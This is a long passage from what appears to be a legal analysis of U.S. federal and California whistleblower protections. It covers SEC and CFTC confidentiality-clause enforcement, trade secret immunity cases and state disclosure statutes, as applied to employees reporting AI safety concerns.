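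The largest penalty for wording alone came in January 2024, over agreements with customers. J.P. Morgan Securities usually asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a release that required them to keep everything about the account secret. The release's carve-out allowed clients to respond to "any inquiry" from the SEC, the brokerage industry's own regulator or any other government entity, but not to contact the SEC first. The SEC (2024) found that at least 362 clients had signed since 2020, censured the firm and imposed an $18 million penalty, or about $50,000 per client.

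Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, described the choice between taking the settlement and reporting a violation as an "either-or proposition" in the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). J.P. Morgan had itself reported some of the disputes to the industry regulator, but the SEC gave it no credit for that. An exception for answering questions also fails to preserve access to whistleblower awards. These go only to people who come forward voluntarily, which generally means before the SEC asks, so a client who obeyed the release could never have earned one.

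On September 9, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies that had expressly allowed workers to file claims with agencies but made them give up any award. Two, AppFolio and TransUnion, had also barred consultants from disclosing confidential information to regulators unless the law compelled it, and required them to notify the company first. Davis Polk pointed out that the in-house lawyers who review consulting contracts often do not review employment agreements and may not know about the rule.

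The penalties ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare, according to KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. Ceresney, June and Riewe write in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments* that the amounts seemed to depend mainly on how many agreements contained the forbidden wording. Andrew Ceresney was the SEC's enforcement director when it brought the KBR case, and by 2024 he was advising companies on how to avoid similar cases.

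### Foot Locker and the slower pace since 2025

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases under the rule, 11 of them in fiscal 2024. After January 2025 it announced no settlement over such wording for 16 months, until it penalized the shoe retailer Foot Locker on May 22, 2026. This was the first such case under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

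Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing Foot Locker employees signed separation agreements that waived whistleblower awards. They included senior executives and staff in finance and legal, who are among the people most likely to know about securities fraud. The clause began with a good carve-out, which preserved the right to file a charge or take part in an investigation and named the SEC. But the next sentence waived "any award of monetary or other benefits" that might result. The SEC found that the agreements asked employees to give up possible awards in exchange for severance, and it imposed a $148,000 penalty (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026).

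Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. But it used several templates and missed some, so the clause remained in some agreements until June. The SEC took the company's cooperation into account but still fined it.

Law firms have drawn different but compatible lessons from the case. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) observed that the SEC was paying fewer awards and bringing fewer cases, yet still enforced this rule without any sign of harm. Debevoise expected the agency to pursue clauses it regards as clear violations, and suggested that $1,000 per agreement might become the standard penalty. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) emphasized how much smaller the penalty was than earlier ones. An employer that still uses an award waiver risks an SEC order, but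 a fine at Foot Locker's rate would be a minor expense for most large companies.

The fine goes to the Treasury, not to the employees who signed the agreement. Only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, so an employee who finds a forbidden clause in her contract can report it but cannot sue under the rule. The rule is more useful to her as a defense, because an employer that sued her for talking to the SEC would be enforcing a confidentiality agreement, which the rule gives as an example of a violation. Dodd-Frank separately allows a whistleblower to sue over retaliation, but only if she reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated.

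### The commodities rule and Trafigura

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, runs a similar award program. In 2017 it adopted a rule in nearly the same words as the SEC's. It first enforced the rule in June 2024, against the commodities trader Trafigura. Trafigura's employment and separation agreements barred staff from sharing company information with third parties and had no express exception for regulators or law enforcement. The CFTC (2024) found that this had caused confusion and impeded voluntary communication with its investigators. Trafigura paid a $55 million penalty, which also covered trading on misappropriated information and manipulating a fuel price benchmark.

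Two of the agency's commissioners objected to the charge. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Trafigura* (2024) supports the settlement overall but argues that an agreement is not an "action," which under the CFTC's regulations "generally means a single captioned judicial or administrative proceeding." It adds that if the agreement were already a violation, the rule would not need to mention enforcing it. When the CFTC proposed the rule in 2016, it described the aim as prohibiting the enforcement of such clauses.

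One weakness in Mersinger's argument from the definition is that the rule also prohibits threatening to enforce an agreement, and a threatening letter is not a judicial proceeding. Her complaint about notice is harder to answer, because the CFTC had given no guidance on the rule in seven years. The SEC's settlements were public, and the CFTC had mentioned the KBR case in a footnote to its proposal, but she doubted that a commodities trader should have to follow another agency's settlements to learn its own obligations.

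Pham (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Settlement Order with Trafigura*, said she had asked for examples of the documents and received one job offer letter and one separation agreement. The letter required written approval before disclosure, but two savings clauses voided any wording that might violate a law or regulation. The separation agreement required employees to cooperate with government investigations. Pham did not vote because she thought she had not seen enough evidence. She complained that lawyers would have to guess which documents needed the "magic words" naming the CFTC.

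The CFTC evidently gave the two savings clauses little weight, much as the labor board does with vague exceptions. It objected that the agreements had no exception for "law enforcement or regulators such as the CFTC," which suggests that a clear reference to government agencies in general would have been enough, without naming the CFTC.

### What an adequate carve-out contains

These orders settle individual cases and do not bind anyone else. Taken together, though, they show fairly clearly what the SEC expects.

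The carve-out has to allow workers to contact the regulator voluntarily. An exception only for subpoenas, legal compulsion or answering an agency's questions is too narrow, as the J.P. Morgan and BlueLinx cases showed. The carve-out should state that workers do not need the company's consent to make contact and do not have to notify the company before or after. It should cover documents as well as conversation, since a report without evidence is easy to ignore. It should also expressly preserve the worker's right to an award.

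A company's other documents must not restrict what the carve-out protects. Davis Polk advised companies to check nondisparagement and cooperation clauses, employees' statements that they have filed no complaints, handbooks, consulting contracts, and the releases attached to stock awards. Foot Locker shows why this is difficult for a large company, where an old template can stay in use after the legal department thinks it has been replaced.

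The wording that the SEC required BlueLinx to adopt is a useful model. BlueLinx had to include a paragraph headed "Protected Rights" in every employee agreement that restricts the use or disclosure of confidential company information. The paragraph preserves employees' ability to file a charge with the SEC, the labor board, the discrimination and workplace safety agencies, or any other federal, state or local agency. It also preserves their ability to communicate with those agencies, provide "documents or other information, without notice to the Company," and receive awards from any of them. This wording meets the main demands of both the SEC and the agencies that enforce labor and discrimination law, although it does not mention discussing pay with colleagues.

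Permission to provide documents does not allow a worker to take everything, as Mary Cafasso's case shows. A worker who gives the SEC only the few files that support her report is in a much better position than one who downloads a whole drive and sorts through it later.

The KBR and BlueLinx texts also differ in a way that affects reports of lawful dangers. KBR's exception covers reports of possible violations of federal law, along with other disclosures that federal whistleblower provisions protect. BlueLinx's paragraph has no such condition and refers to the ability to "communicate with any Government Agencies." Read literally, it would let an employee tell an agency about a danger that breaks no law. An employer could reply that the sentence continues "or otherwise participate in any investigation or proceeding," which implies that the communication must also be part of an investigation.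 The literal reading seems the better one for a court to adopt, since an employee reading the paragraph would hardly notice the distinction. But the SEC did not discuss the point, and the rule does not require such broad wording.

### When a safety report is also a report about investors

The rule requires an exception only for possible violations of securities law. Whether it helps an AI company employee with a safety concern therefore depends on what the company has told its investors.

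A company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. The law covers private companies raising money as well as listed ones. Suppose the company in LawAI's biological-weapon example is raising money and tells investors that the model passed all its biological safety tests. The employee who ran the tests has evidence of a possible securities violation. Rule 21F-17 bars the company from using the confidentiality agreement to stop her from reporting it to the SEC, and she could receive an award if the report led to a large enough penalty.

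The same reasoning would apply if a company falsely claimed to have delayed releases until outside experts approved them, or told investors it had spent a fifth of its computing power on safety when the real figure was far lower. Someone inside the company can check these specific statements against its records. A promise to "take safety seriously" is a much weaker basis, because courts usually consider such language too vague for an investor to rely on.

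Materiality can also be a problem, because securities law protects investors, and a danger to strangers matters to them mainly through its effect on the company's value. An AI developer might argue that a small chance of helping a terrorist would not have changed its share price. The employee could answer that a single disaster might bring enormous lawsuits, lost customers and a government ban. That answer is plausible for a severe risk, but it makes her report depend on the company's finances rather than the number of people who might die.

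Silence is harder to challenge than a false statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Listed companies must describe their material risks in regular filings, so leaving out a known danger might break those requirements. A private company usually has no such duty to the public. If it says nothing to investors about biological risks, the employee may have no securities violation to report, even if her test results are alarming.

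Securities law gives the employee almost no route for reporting a danger that the company has disclosed to investors. Suppose the company tells them that tests found the model could help make a biological weapon, that its safeguards are easy to get around, and that it will release the model anyway. Investors can refuse to buy or demand a lower price, and nobody has deceived them. The employee's warning would then concern a risk that investors have accepted on behalf of people who had no say in it. She could still report a clause in her contract that violates the rule, and whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024. But such a clause would not make the release a securities violation.

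Even a successful report has limited use as a safety measure. The SEC can penalize a company for lying to investors about a model and make it correct those statements, but securities law gives the agency no general power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Some proposals would copy Rule 21F-17 for AI risks, so that employees could warn the government about those risks without having to claim that investors were deceived.

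## Trade secret law since 2016: immunity for confidential reports and the notice employers must give

The evidence behind a safety report is often a trade secret, and an employer can sue over a trade secret even if the worker never signed a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026, a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss trade secret claims against a former employee who had signed no such agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA* (2026). Rule 21F-17 would rarely help in such a case because it concerns only communication with the SEC. Section 1833(b) of title 18 is broader and protects workers from trade secret liability when they confidentially report a suspected violation of any law to any government official. Congress enacted it in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, along with a provision that employers are supposed to include notice of this immunity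 in their agreements.

### Trade secret claims before the act

The U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2022) defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information that has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a confidentiality agreement helps prove that. In a case reported in January 2026, a federal appeals court revived a company's claim over its software after finding that the company had adequately alleged secrecy. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *DTSA claim shouldn’t have been dismissed, 4th Circuit rules* (2026) reports that the defendants had been required to sign a contract that included a confidentiality agreement. An employer that dropped its confidentiality terms to reassure whistleblowers would therefore weaken its trade secret claims against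 people who steal its secrets.

State law used to govern most trade secret disputes. The 2016 act let owners sue under federal law as well. Federal courts received more than 1,500 trade secret cases in 2025, a record, and over 80 percent included claims under the act, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*.

Before the act, a whistleblower facing such a suit could ask the judge for a public-policy exception. The judge would consider what the information was, how the whistleblower had obtained it and why she disclosed it. A 2016 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog noted that, under this approach, an employer could sue a worker for breach of contract over a report to the government, even if the secret never became public. The post added that most potential whistleblowers did not know about the exception.

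In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, Menell (2017) proposed replacing this guesswork with a fixed procedure. Workers could disclose secrets to "trusted intermediaries," meaning officials and lawyers, who already have duties to keep them confidential. Congress based section 1833(b) on an earlier draft of the article.

### The conditions for immunity

Section 1833(b) protects workers from civil and criminal liability under both federal and state trade secret laws. To qualify, the worker must disclose the secret to a federal, state or local government official or to a lawyer. An older exception in the federal criminal law required the official to have authority over the subject, but section 1833(b) does not. The disclosure can be indirect, so a worker's lawyer may pass documents to an agency. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a newspaper, a foreign regulator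 or an outside safety researcher.

The worker must make the disclosure "in confidence." The act does not define the phrase, but a worker who sends the same file to an agency and a reporter has clearly not met this requirement.

The worker must disclose the secret "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This can be a violation of any law, including a local ordinance, and the suspicion need not be correct. Because the immunity covers investigation, a worker who suspects that her employer broke the law can show her lawyer the documents to find out, and she should keep her immunity even if the lawyer concludes that the employer did not.

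A separate rule lets a worker include a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed in a lawsuit or similar proceeding if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. The rule has no requirement about her purpose or a violation of law. But it does little for someone who wants to report a lawful danger, because she would first need a legal claim of her own or someone else's case to file in. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case. She must file any document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order.

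The section does not excuse conduct that other laws prohibit, such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means." An employee who breaks into a colleague's account to collect evidence could therefore still be liable.

### Which contracts need the notice

An employer must give notice of the immunity in every employee contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, if the parties signed or updated it after May 11, 2016. Gordon Rees' *Notice Requirements for Employers Under the Defense of Trade Secrets Act* lists many contracts besides the standard hiring agreement, including pay agreements, separation agreements, some job applications and agreements about using personal devices for work. An employer may therefore owe the same worker several notices.

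The act's notice duty treats individual contractors and consultants as employees. They often see the same secrets as permanent staff, and an AI developer may hire them to look for dangerous abilities in its models. The duty does not cover contracts with other businesses, according to JD Supra's *Update Federal Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A developer that hires a testing firm owes the firm no notice, but the firm must include one in its agreements with its testers.

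The employer can write the notice into the contract or have the contract refer to a policy document it has given the worker. That document must set out the employer's policy for reporting suspected violations of law. Read literally, this option does not require the policy to describe the immunity, so a worker could sign a contract that complies with the act and never learn of the immunity. Menell had recommended a prominent notice in the agreement itself, so that workers would know about the protected way to report and take care with secrets when using it. The act prescribes no wording, and Gordon Rees advised employers that more detail is better than less.

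### The price of leaving it out

Suppose a departing engineer takes designs and causes $2 million in actual losses, and a court finds that the theft was willful and malicious. Under the act, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the actual damages, which here is $4 million, and order the engineer to pay the employer's reasonable attorney fees. If the employer never gave the engineer the notice, it cannot recover the exemplary damages or the fees, so the most it can win under the act falls from $6 million plus fees to $2 million.

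The employer can still claim the $2 million and ask for an injunction. It may also sue under state trade secret law, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Want to Protect Your Trade Secrets* (2019) noted, and the notice rule does not limit what it can recover under that law.

Courts enforce the penalty. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a Michigan federal court held that owners who had not given notice could not recover exemplary damages or fees, according to Troutman Pepper's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*. But the $4 million is a maximum, and even an employer that gives notice may not get it. In *Proofpoint, Inc. et al v. Vade Secure, Incorporated et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that it had previously weighed six factors and denied exemplary damages despite a finding of willful and malicious misappropriation.

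No agency fines an employer for omitting the notice. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore described the notice as optional for employers willing to give up the extra remedies. Losing those remedies is a much weaker incentive than the SEC's penalties under Rule 21F-17.

The penalty also does little for whistleblowers. A worker who qualifies for immunity owes no trade secret damages whether or not she received a notice, so the employer loses money only when it sues someone who does not qualify, such as an engineer who took designs to a competitor. A worker who stayed silent because nobody told her about the immunity gets nothing from the penalty.

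### Who has to prove the immunity, and when

The first court to apply the immunity read it narrowly. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, spoke to the company's lawyers in September 2016 during an internal investigation of its claims practices. Over the following days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and bags of documents, and he also took a company laptop. He gave the documents to his own lawyer and refused to return them. Unum sued him for trade secret misappropriation and conversion (wrongfully keeping someone else's property).

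In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts treated the immunity as an affirmative defense, which the defendant must establish. Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, when a judge generally has to accept the employer's account of the facts. Unum's complaint did not show which documents he had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The judge also found it unclear what violation Loftus suspected. The judge therefore let the trade secret claims go ahead.

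In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Menell objected that an immunity should spare a whistleblower the lawsuit as well as the damages. He proposed that once a worker swears that she gave the documents only to a lawyer or official, and only to report or investigate a violation, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. Otherwise any employer could put a whistleblower through expensive litigation by questioning her motives. He also rejected the judge's emphasis on Loftus not having filed a whistleblower suit yet, because nearly every such case begins with a private visit to a lawyer.

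The statute's wording only partly supports Menell. The provision is headed "Immunity," but it provides that a worker "shall not be held" liable, which describes how a case should end and does not clearly prevent the employer from starting one. His practical point is stronger, because a worker who wins after a year of exchanging evidence has already suffered much of the harm Congress wanted to prevent.

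Later courts have generally kept the burden on the worker, though some workers have won early. The first was Wendy Christian, who had sued the drug company Lannett for discrimination. During the case she handed over more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had given to her lawyers, and Lannett countersued. In 2018 a Pennsylvania federal court dismissed the trade secret claim because she had disclosed the documents to her lawyers as part of a lawsuit over alleged violations of law. Trading Secrets' *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) concluded that workers can invoke the immunity more easily after suing, because the judge can then see what violation they allege.

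Michael Pircio won his case early without having sued first. He worked for Clearsulting, which advised the power company FirstEnergy on its financial controls. In 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies alleged that he took 57 files after Clearsulting fired him.

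In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defense, but dismissed the trade secret claims anyway. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer stating that only the lawyer and, through him, government officials had received the documents. They argued that further evidence might reveal another motive. The judge called this speculation and said that even impure motives would not matter if Pircio had disclosed the documents to no one else.

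Pircio was lucky that the companies attached the letter, because another employer could leave it out. The same court discussed two cases in which workers had sent company documents to their personal email accounts and then invoked the immunity. In both, the judges refused to dismiss at the outset because the complaints did not establish what the workers had done with the documents. A worker will therefore probably have to prove her immunity, and she may not get the chance until well into the case.

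### Workers who take documents in bulk

Section 1833(b) sets no limit on how many documents a worker may disclose and does not require each one to be relevant. Some earlier courts had expected whistleblowers to hand over only relevant material, and Menell wrote that this burden discouraged people without legal training from coming forward.

But a worker who takes many documents is more exposed to other claims. Loftus conceded that Unum had a plausible conversion claim, which the judge thought Unum was likely to win. Based on that claim alone, the judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy all copies and give nothing to any third party without permission. The documents probably included policyholders' health records, so Unum had a serious reason to want them back. Menell argued that the order would also stop Loftus from taking evidence to the government.

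FirstEnergy and Clearsulting also argued that section 1833(b) excuses only the disclosure of a secret, so Pircio was still liable for acquiring it improperly. The judge disagreed because the companies alleged only that Pircio had exceeded his permissions, which is not among the "improper means" that the act lists. He thought it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it.

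The immunity did not cover the companies' claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. That claim failed only because the regional appeals court reads the law as aimed at hackers, and Clearsulting conceded that Pircio was not one. The judge left the remaining state-law claims for a state court, so Pircio could still be sued again over the same files.

A whistleblower's immunity also does not cover other uses of the documents. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah federal court protected disclosures to a lawyer and the Justice Department about possible health care fraud, but not the alleged use of the same secrets to compete with their owner.

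### Whether a contract claim survives

The immunity covers only trade secret law, so an employer could still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement even if a report is immune.

The statute's wording favors the employer. Congress had expressly voided contract waivers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but did not do so here. Except as it expressly provides, section 1833(b) also preserves liability for acts otherwise prohibited by law, although a breach of contract may not count as such an act.

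The worker's best reply is that the immunity would then achieve very little, because most people who know a company's secrets have signed a confidentiality agreement. Misuse of those agreements was also one of the problems that led to the provision. The act requires employers to give notice of the immunity in the same contracts they would be enforcing, and a worker who read that notice would hardly expect to owe damages under the contract.

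The Ohio judge accepted a version of this argument in Pircio's case. He held that Clearsulting could not sue for breach of contract to the extent that Pircio had engaged in protected activity, because Pircio's employment agreement incorporated section 1833(b). This is one trial court's ruling and depends on the wording of one contract. But it suggests that the notice may help a worker more than the penalty for omitting it does, since the notice can make the immunity part of the contract.

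The form of the notice may matter for the same reason. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner recommended a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement, or in any other agreement or company policy, is intended to conflict with the statutory protection. A worker could quote that sentence in her defense against a contract claim. Her argument would be weaker if her contract only referred to a reporting policy, because employers usually write their policies to avoid creating contractual rights. If her contract had neither, she would have to rely on the uncertain public-policy test that Mary Cafasso's case illustrates.

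Contract claims can also succeed where trade secret claims fail. In *Lothamer Tax Resolution, Inc. et al. v. Kimmel*, former employee Paul Kimmel had accused a tax services company on LinkedIn of poor data security and of violating a federal regulation. In August 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan thought the company unlikely to win on its trade secret claims, but ordered Kimmel to remove the post because he had signed a nondisparagement clause. The immunity could not have protected the post anyway, because it was public.

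### Reports of a danger that breaks no law

The employee in LawAI's biological-weapon example has no immunity unless she suspects a violation of law, such as a lie to investors about the tests. An employer might still argue that she did not act "solely" to report the lie because her real aim was to warn about the danger. The Ohio judge's approach would help her, since he looked at who received the documents and did not require pure motives.

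An employee who is unsure whether a release is legal can ask a lawyer. But if the lawyer says it is, she can hardly claim afterward that she suspects a violation, and a later report to the government would probably not qualify for immunity. New duties for AI developers, such as those in California's SB 53, indirectly expand the immunity because an employee can report a breach of them as a violation of law.

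Without immunity, she would not automatically be liable under trade secret law, because the company would have to show that what she disclosed was a trade secret. The prompts that defeated the model's safeguards might well qualify, since a competitor could learn from them. It would be harder to show that the mere fact that the model failed a safety test is a trade secret, because the company's main reason for hiding it may be embarrassment rather than a competitor's potential advantage. She could also invoke the older public-policy exception, whose factors do not include a violation of law. But both arguments concern trade secrets, and the test result would still be confidential under her contract.

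### Why Congress drew the immunity narrowly

Limiting disclosure to officials and lawyers preserves a secret's commercial value, which is especially important at AI companies. The most valuable secret is often a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. LawAI warned that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain a competitor's weights and research methods by hiring its staff. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

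Safety evidence can also be dangerous to publish. A convincing report that a model helps with biological weapons might include the prompts that got past its safeguards and the answers it gave. Publishing them could give a terrorist the help the employee was trying to prevent. Kimmel's case was similar on a small scale. The company said his post led to more attempts to break into its customer website, which it began shutting down at night and on weekends. Kimmel argued that the public needed to know about the weaknesses, but the judge found that his post had made them worse.

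These are good reasons to require confidentiality, but they do not explain why the worker must also suspect a violation. An official can keep test results secret whether or not the release was legal. A better reason for the suspicion requirement is that it gives courts something definite to check. Without it, an employee could send a company's most valuable secrets to any local official and justify it with a vague fear about the future. Many officials also have no secure way to store such material and no power to act on a lawful danger.

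A narrower rule that protected only reports of serious dangers made to an office equipped to handle them could meet most of these objections. LawAI suggested a designated government channel for AI reports and thought it might ease companies' worries about their secrets, especially if no other channel had legal protection. An employee would rarely need to send such an office the model weights, since a summary of the tests would usually be enough for it to start asking questions.

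## State laws since 2018: prescribed wording for unlawful acts at work

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employers word their own immunity notices, but since 2018 several states have prescribed some of the wording in employment contracts. They began with agreements that hid sexual harassment, and some later extended the rules to other misconduct. California's version now covers any conduct that a worker reasonably believes is unlawful. California law matters most for AI companies, because most of the people who build frontier models work there, as LawAI pointed out.

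### Reports of violations under Labor Code section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law is much older than these rules. Besides prohibiting retaliation, it bars employers from adopting or enforcing any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations. An earlier version protected only reports to government agencies. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an employee may also report to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may testify before a public body conducting an investigation. The section does not list journalists or outside safety researchers among the permitted recipients.

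In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that the section protects an employee who reports a violation to an employer that already knows about it. That helps safety staff, whose managers have often seen the same test results.

The section covers violations of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, so it reaches far more subjects than the SEC's Rule 21F-17. But it does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who break those policies. Under this exception, an employer could argue that an engineer who gave the state attorney general a secret test report had lost her protection from dismissal. The federal immunity might protect her from a trade secret claim over the report, but it would not prevent her dismissal. A court may hesitate to read the exception so broadly, since many reports of technical misconduct contain secret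 information. Until a court decides the question, an engineer is safer describing the violation without the technical details.

An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and the court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the penalty "meagre" for a large AI developer. It also notes that the section protects employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. However, the section treats some businesses that get workers through a staffing agency as employers, so a tester placed by an agency may be better protected than a freelancer doing the same work.

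### Whether a signed contract is a "policy"

Section 1102.5 does not mention agreements, and LawAI doubted that such wording covers an individual contract. Other California statutes support that narrow reading. Labor Code section 232 forbids employers from making a worker sign "a waiver or other document" that denies her right to disclose her wages. When the legislature wrote section 1107.1 for AI developers in 2025, it added contracts to the usual list of rules, regulations and policies, which would have been unnecessary if "policy" already included contracts.

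On the broader reading, an employer that makes every recruit sign the same confidentiality form has a policy of requiring silence, and the form implements it. Otherwise a company could avoid the law by moving a sentence from its handbook into its contracts.

In *Hamilton v. Juul Labs*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Marcie Hamilton alleged that the e-cigarette maker required all employees to sign substantially similar offer letters, which made the job conditional on a confidentiality agreement. The agreement covered anything whose disclosure "could be detrimental to the interests of the Company," and employees had to prove that information was not confidential.

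The judge at first dismissed her claim under section 1102.5, but for a different reason, reading Juul's agreement as protecting only proprietary information. The judge followed the approach of *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), in which the California Supreme Court interpreted a broad release of claims as leaving out rights that the law does not let workers waive. Hamilton then added allegations about Juul's practices. She and another former employee said senior executives had told staff not to write down any information about illegal conduct or the health dangers of Juul's products. In January 2021 the judge let the suit go forward, the National Law Review reported.

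A California trial court later reviewed a signed Google agreement under the same section. Neither court appears to have discussed whether a contract is a "policy," so their decisions only modestly support the broader reading, under which it is. That reading is still the more convincing one for a standard form, but it is much weaker for a severance agreement that a company negotiates with one person, such as a departing head of safety. She might instead rely on Labor Code section 432.5, which forbids an employer to make an employee agree in writing to a term the employer knows is prohibited by law, but she would have to prove what the employer knew.

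Under *Edwards*, a judge can uphold a broad clause by assuming that it contains carve-outs, even though an employee who reads it sees none. The labor board rejected that kind of reasoning in *Ingram Book* because workers can't be expected to know which exceptions the law would read into a rule.

### Working conditions and the Google case

Labor Code section 232.5, added in 2002, bars employers from requiring employees to stay silent about working conditions as a condition of employment. It does not let employees disclose trade secrets or proprietary information without consent. It overlaps with Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, but it also protects supervisors and people who act alone.

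The difference mattered to a Google product manager who sued as John Doe in 2016. He had also filed a charge with the labor board, but its regional director left his firing out of the resulting complaint because he was a supervisor. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), Google argued to the California Court of Appeal that federal labor law displaced the state claims. The court disagreed, explaining that the California provisions protect employees as individuals, whereas the federal act is mainly about workers joining together. A team leader at an AI company could therefore rely on section 232.5 if she told a reporter that her testers work 80-hour weeks, even if she has no rights under Section 7. But a product's danger to the public is not a working condition under either state or federal law.

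The case also tested a carve-out in Google's employment agreement. The agreement prohibited staff from disclosing "any information in any form" that related to Google's business and was not generally known, but a later section protected disclosures to government agencies, naming the SEC, the EEOC and the labor board. Doe and two other workers argued that such assurances were meaningless because, in practice, Google threatened people for disclosing any information at all.

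In 2022 the San Francisco Superior Court refused in *Doe v. Google* to rule for the workers on whistleblowing before trial, partly because they had not shown what was wrong with the carve-out. The judge found only that the workers had not proved the agreement unlawful from its wording, not that it was lawful on that point. But the judge also held that the agreement defined confidential information so broadly that it worked as a ban on joining a competitor, which California law prohibits. Even a good carve-out for reports to agencies therefore does not make an overbroad definition lawful. Many technology companies use similar definitions, as did the agreement Mary Cafasso signed.

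Google settled in 2023 for $27 million without admitting wrongdoing. Most of the money was to go to the state because the workers had sued on its behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* that about 100,000 employees would get roughly $20 to $70 each. Google had resolved the labor board's complaint over its confidentiality rules by withdrawing some restrictions and posting a notice for 60 days. The state suit cost more partly because it included the competition claims, so the settlement does not show what a defective carve-out alone would cost.

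### Settlements under Code of Civil Procedure section 1001

After the #MeToo movement exposed how secret settlements had protected serial harassers, California restricted them in 2018. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure voids any settlement term that keeps the facts of certain claims secret, once the worker has filed those claims in court or with an agency. It first covered only sexual assault, sexual harassment and sex discrimination. That left out people like Ifeoma Ozoma, who said Pinterest had discriminated against her because of her race and feared bankruptcy if she broke her confidentiality agreement by speaking about it. For agreements signed since January 2022, the section covers workplace harassment and discrimination based on any characteristic that state law protects.

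The parties may still keep the settlement amount secret. They may also hide the worker's identity if she asks, unless a government body is a party. Section 1001 prescribes no wording and does not apply to disputes about product safety, so it does little for an AI safety researcher who settles a claim over her dismissal. A separate 2018 law helps her somewhat more by preventing a settlement from barring testimony about the dispute in legislative, administrative or court proceedings.

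### The statement that California prescribes

The broadest of these provisions is Government Code section 12964.5. The 2018 version barred employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts in exchange for a job, raise or bonus. It did not cover severance agreements, because workers sign those when they leave. Senate Bill 331, the Silenced No More Act, extended the section to severance agreements from January 2022 and added a required statement.

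Under Section 12964.5 of the California Government Code, employers must include a statement with any nondisparagement clause or other term that restricts what a worker may disclose about workplace conditions. The statement must make clear that nothing in the agreement prevents the worker from discussing or disclosing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment, discrimination, or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful." Employers may change the wording if the substance stays the same.

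The statement does not limit who may hear the disclosure. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 331 (Leyva)* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected that departing workers would be able to make accusations in newspapers or on social media. The paragraph that the SEC required BlueLinx to adopt preserves communication only with government agencies, so it would not satisfy California law, and an employer with staff in California needs both that paragraph and the state's statement.

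The committee read "unlawful acts in the workplace" to cover more than mistreatment of staff. In one of its examples, a restaurant cannot stop employees from disclosing that it makes hamburgers from spoiled meat in violation of health codes, although the victims are customers. But the restaurant can forbid them to say that its burgers taste bad, because serving a bad burger is legal. The phrase would also not cover a meal that was dangerous but broke no health code, or an AI model that helped with biological weapons, if no law restricted the model's release.

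Employers may still protect trade secrets, proprietary information and confidential information "that does not involve unlawful acts" at work. The quoted words may qualify all three items or only the third. If only the third, an employer could withhold a trade secret even when it was evidence of a crime. The committee seemed to assume otherwise, since it joked that the protection might not extend to a "trade secret" that was a plan for robbing a bank. Under either reading, an employer may keep lawful product information secret.

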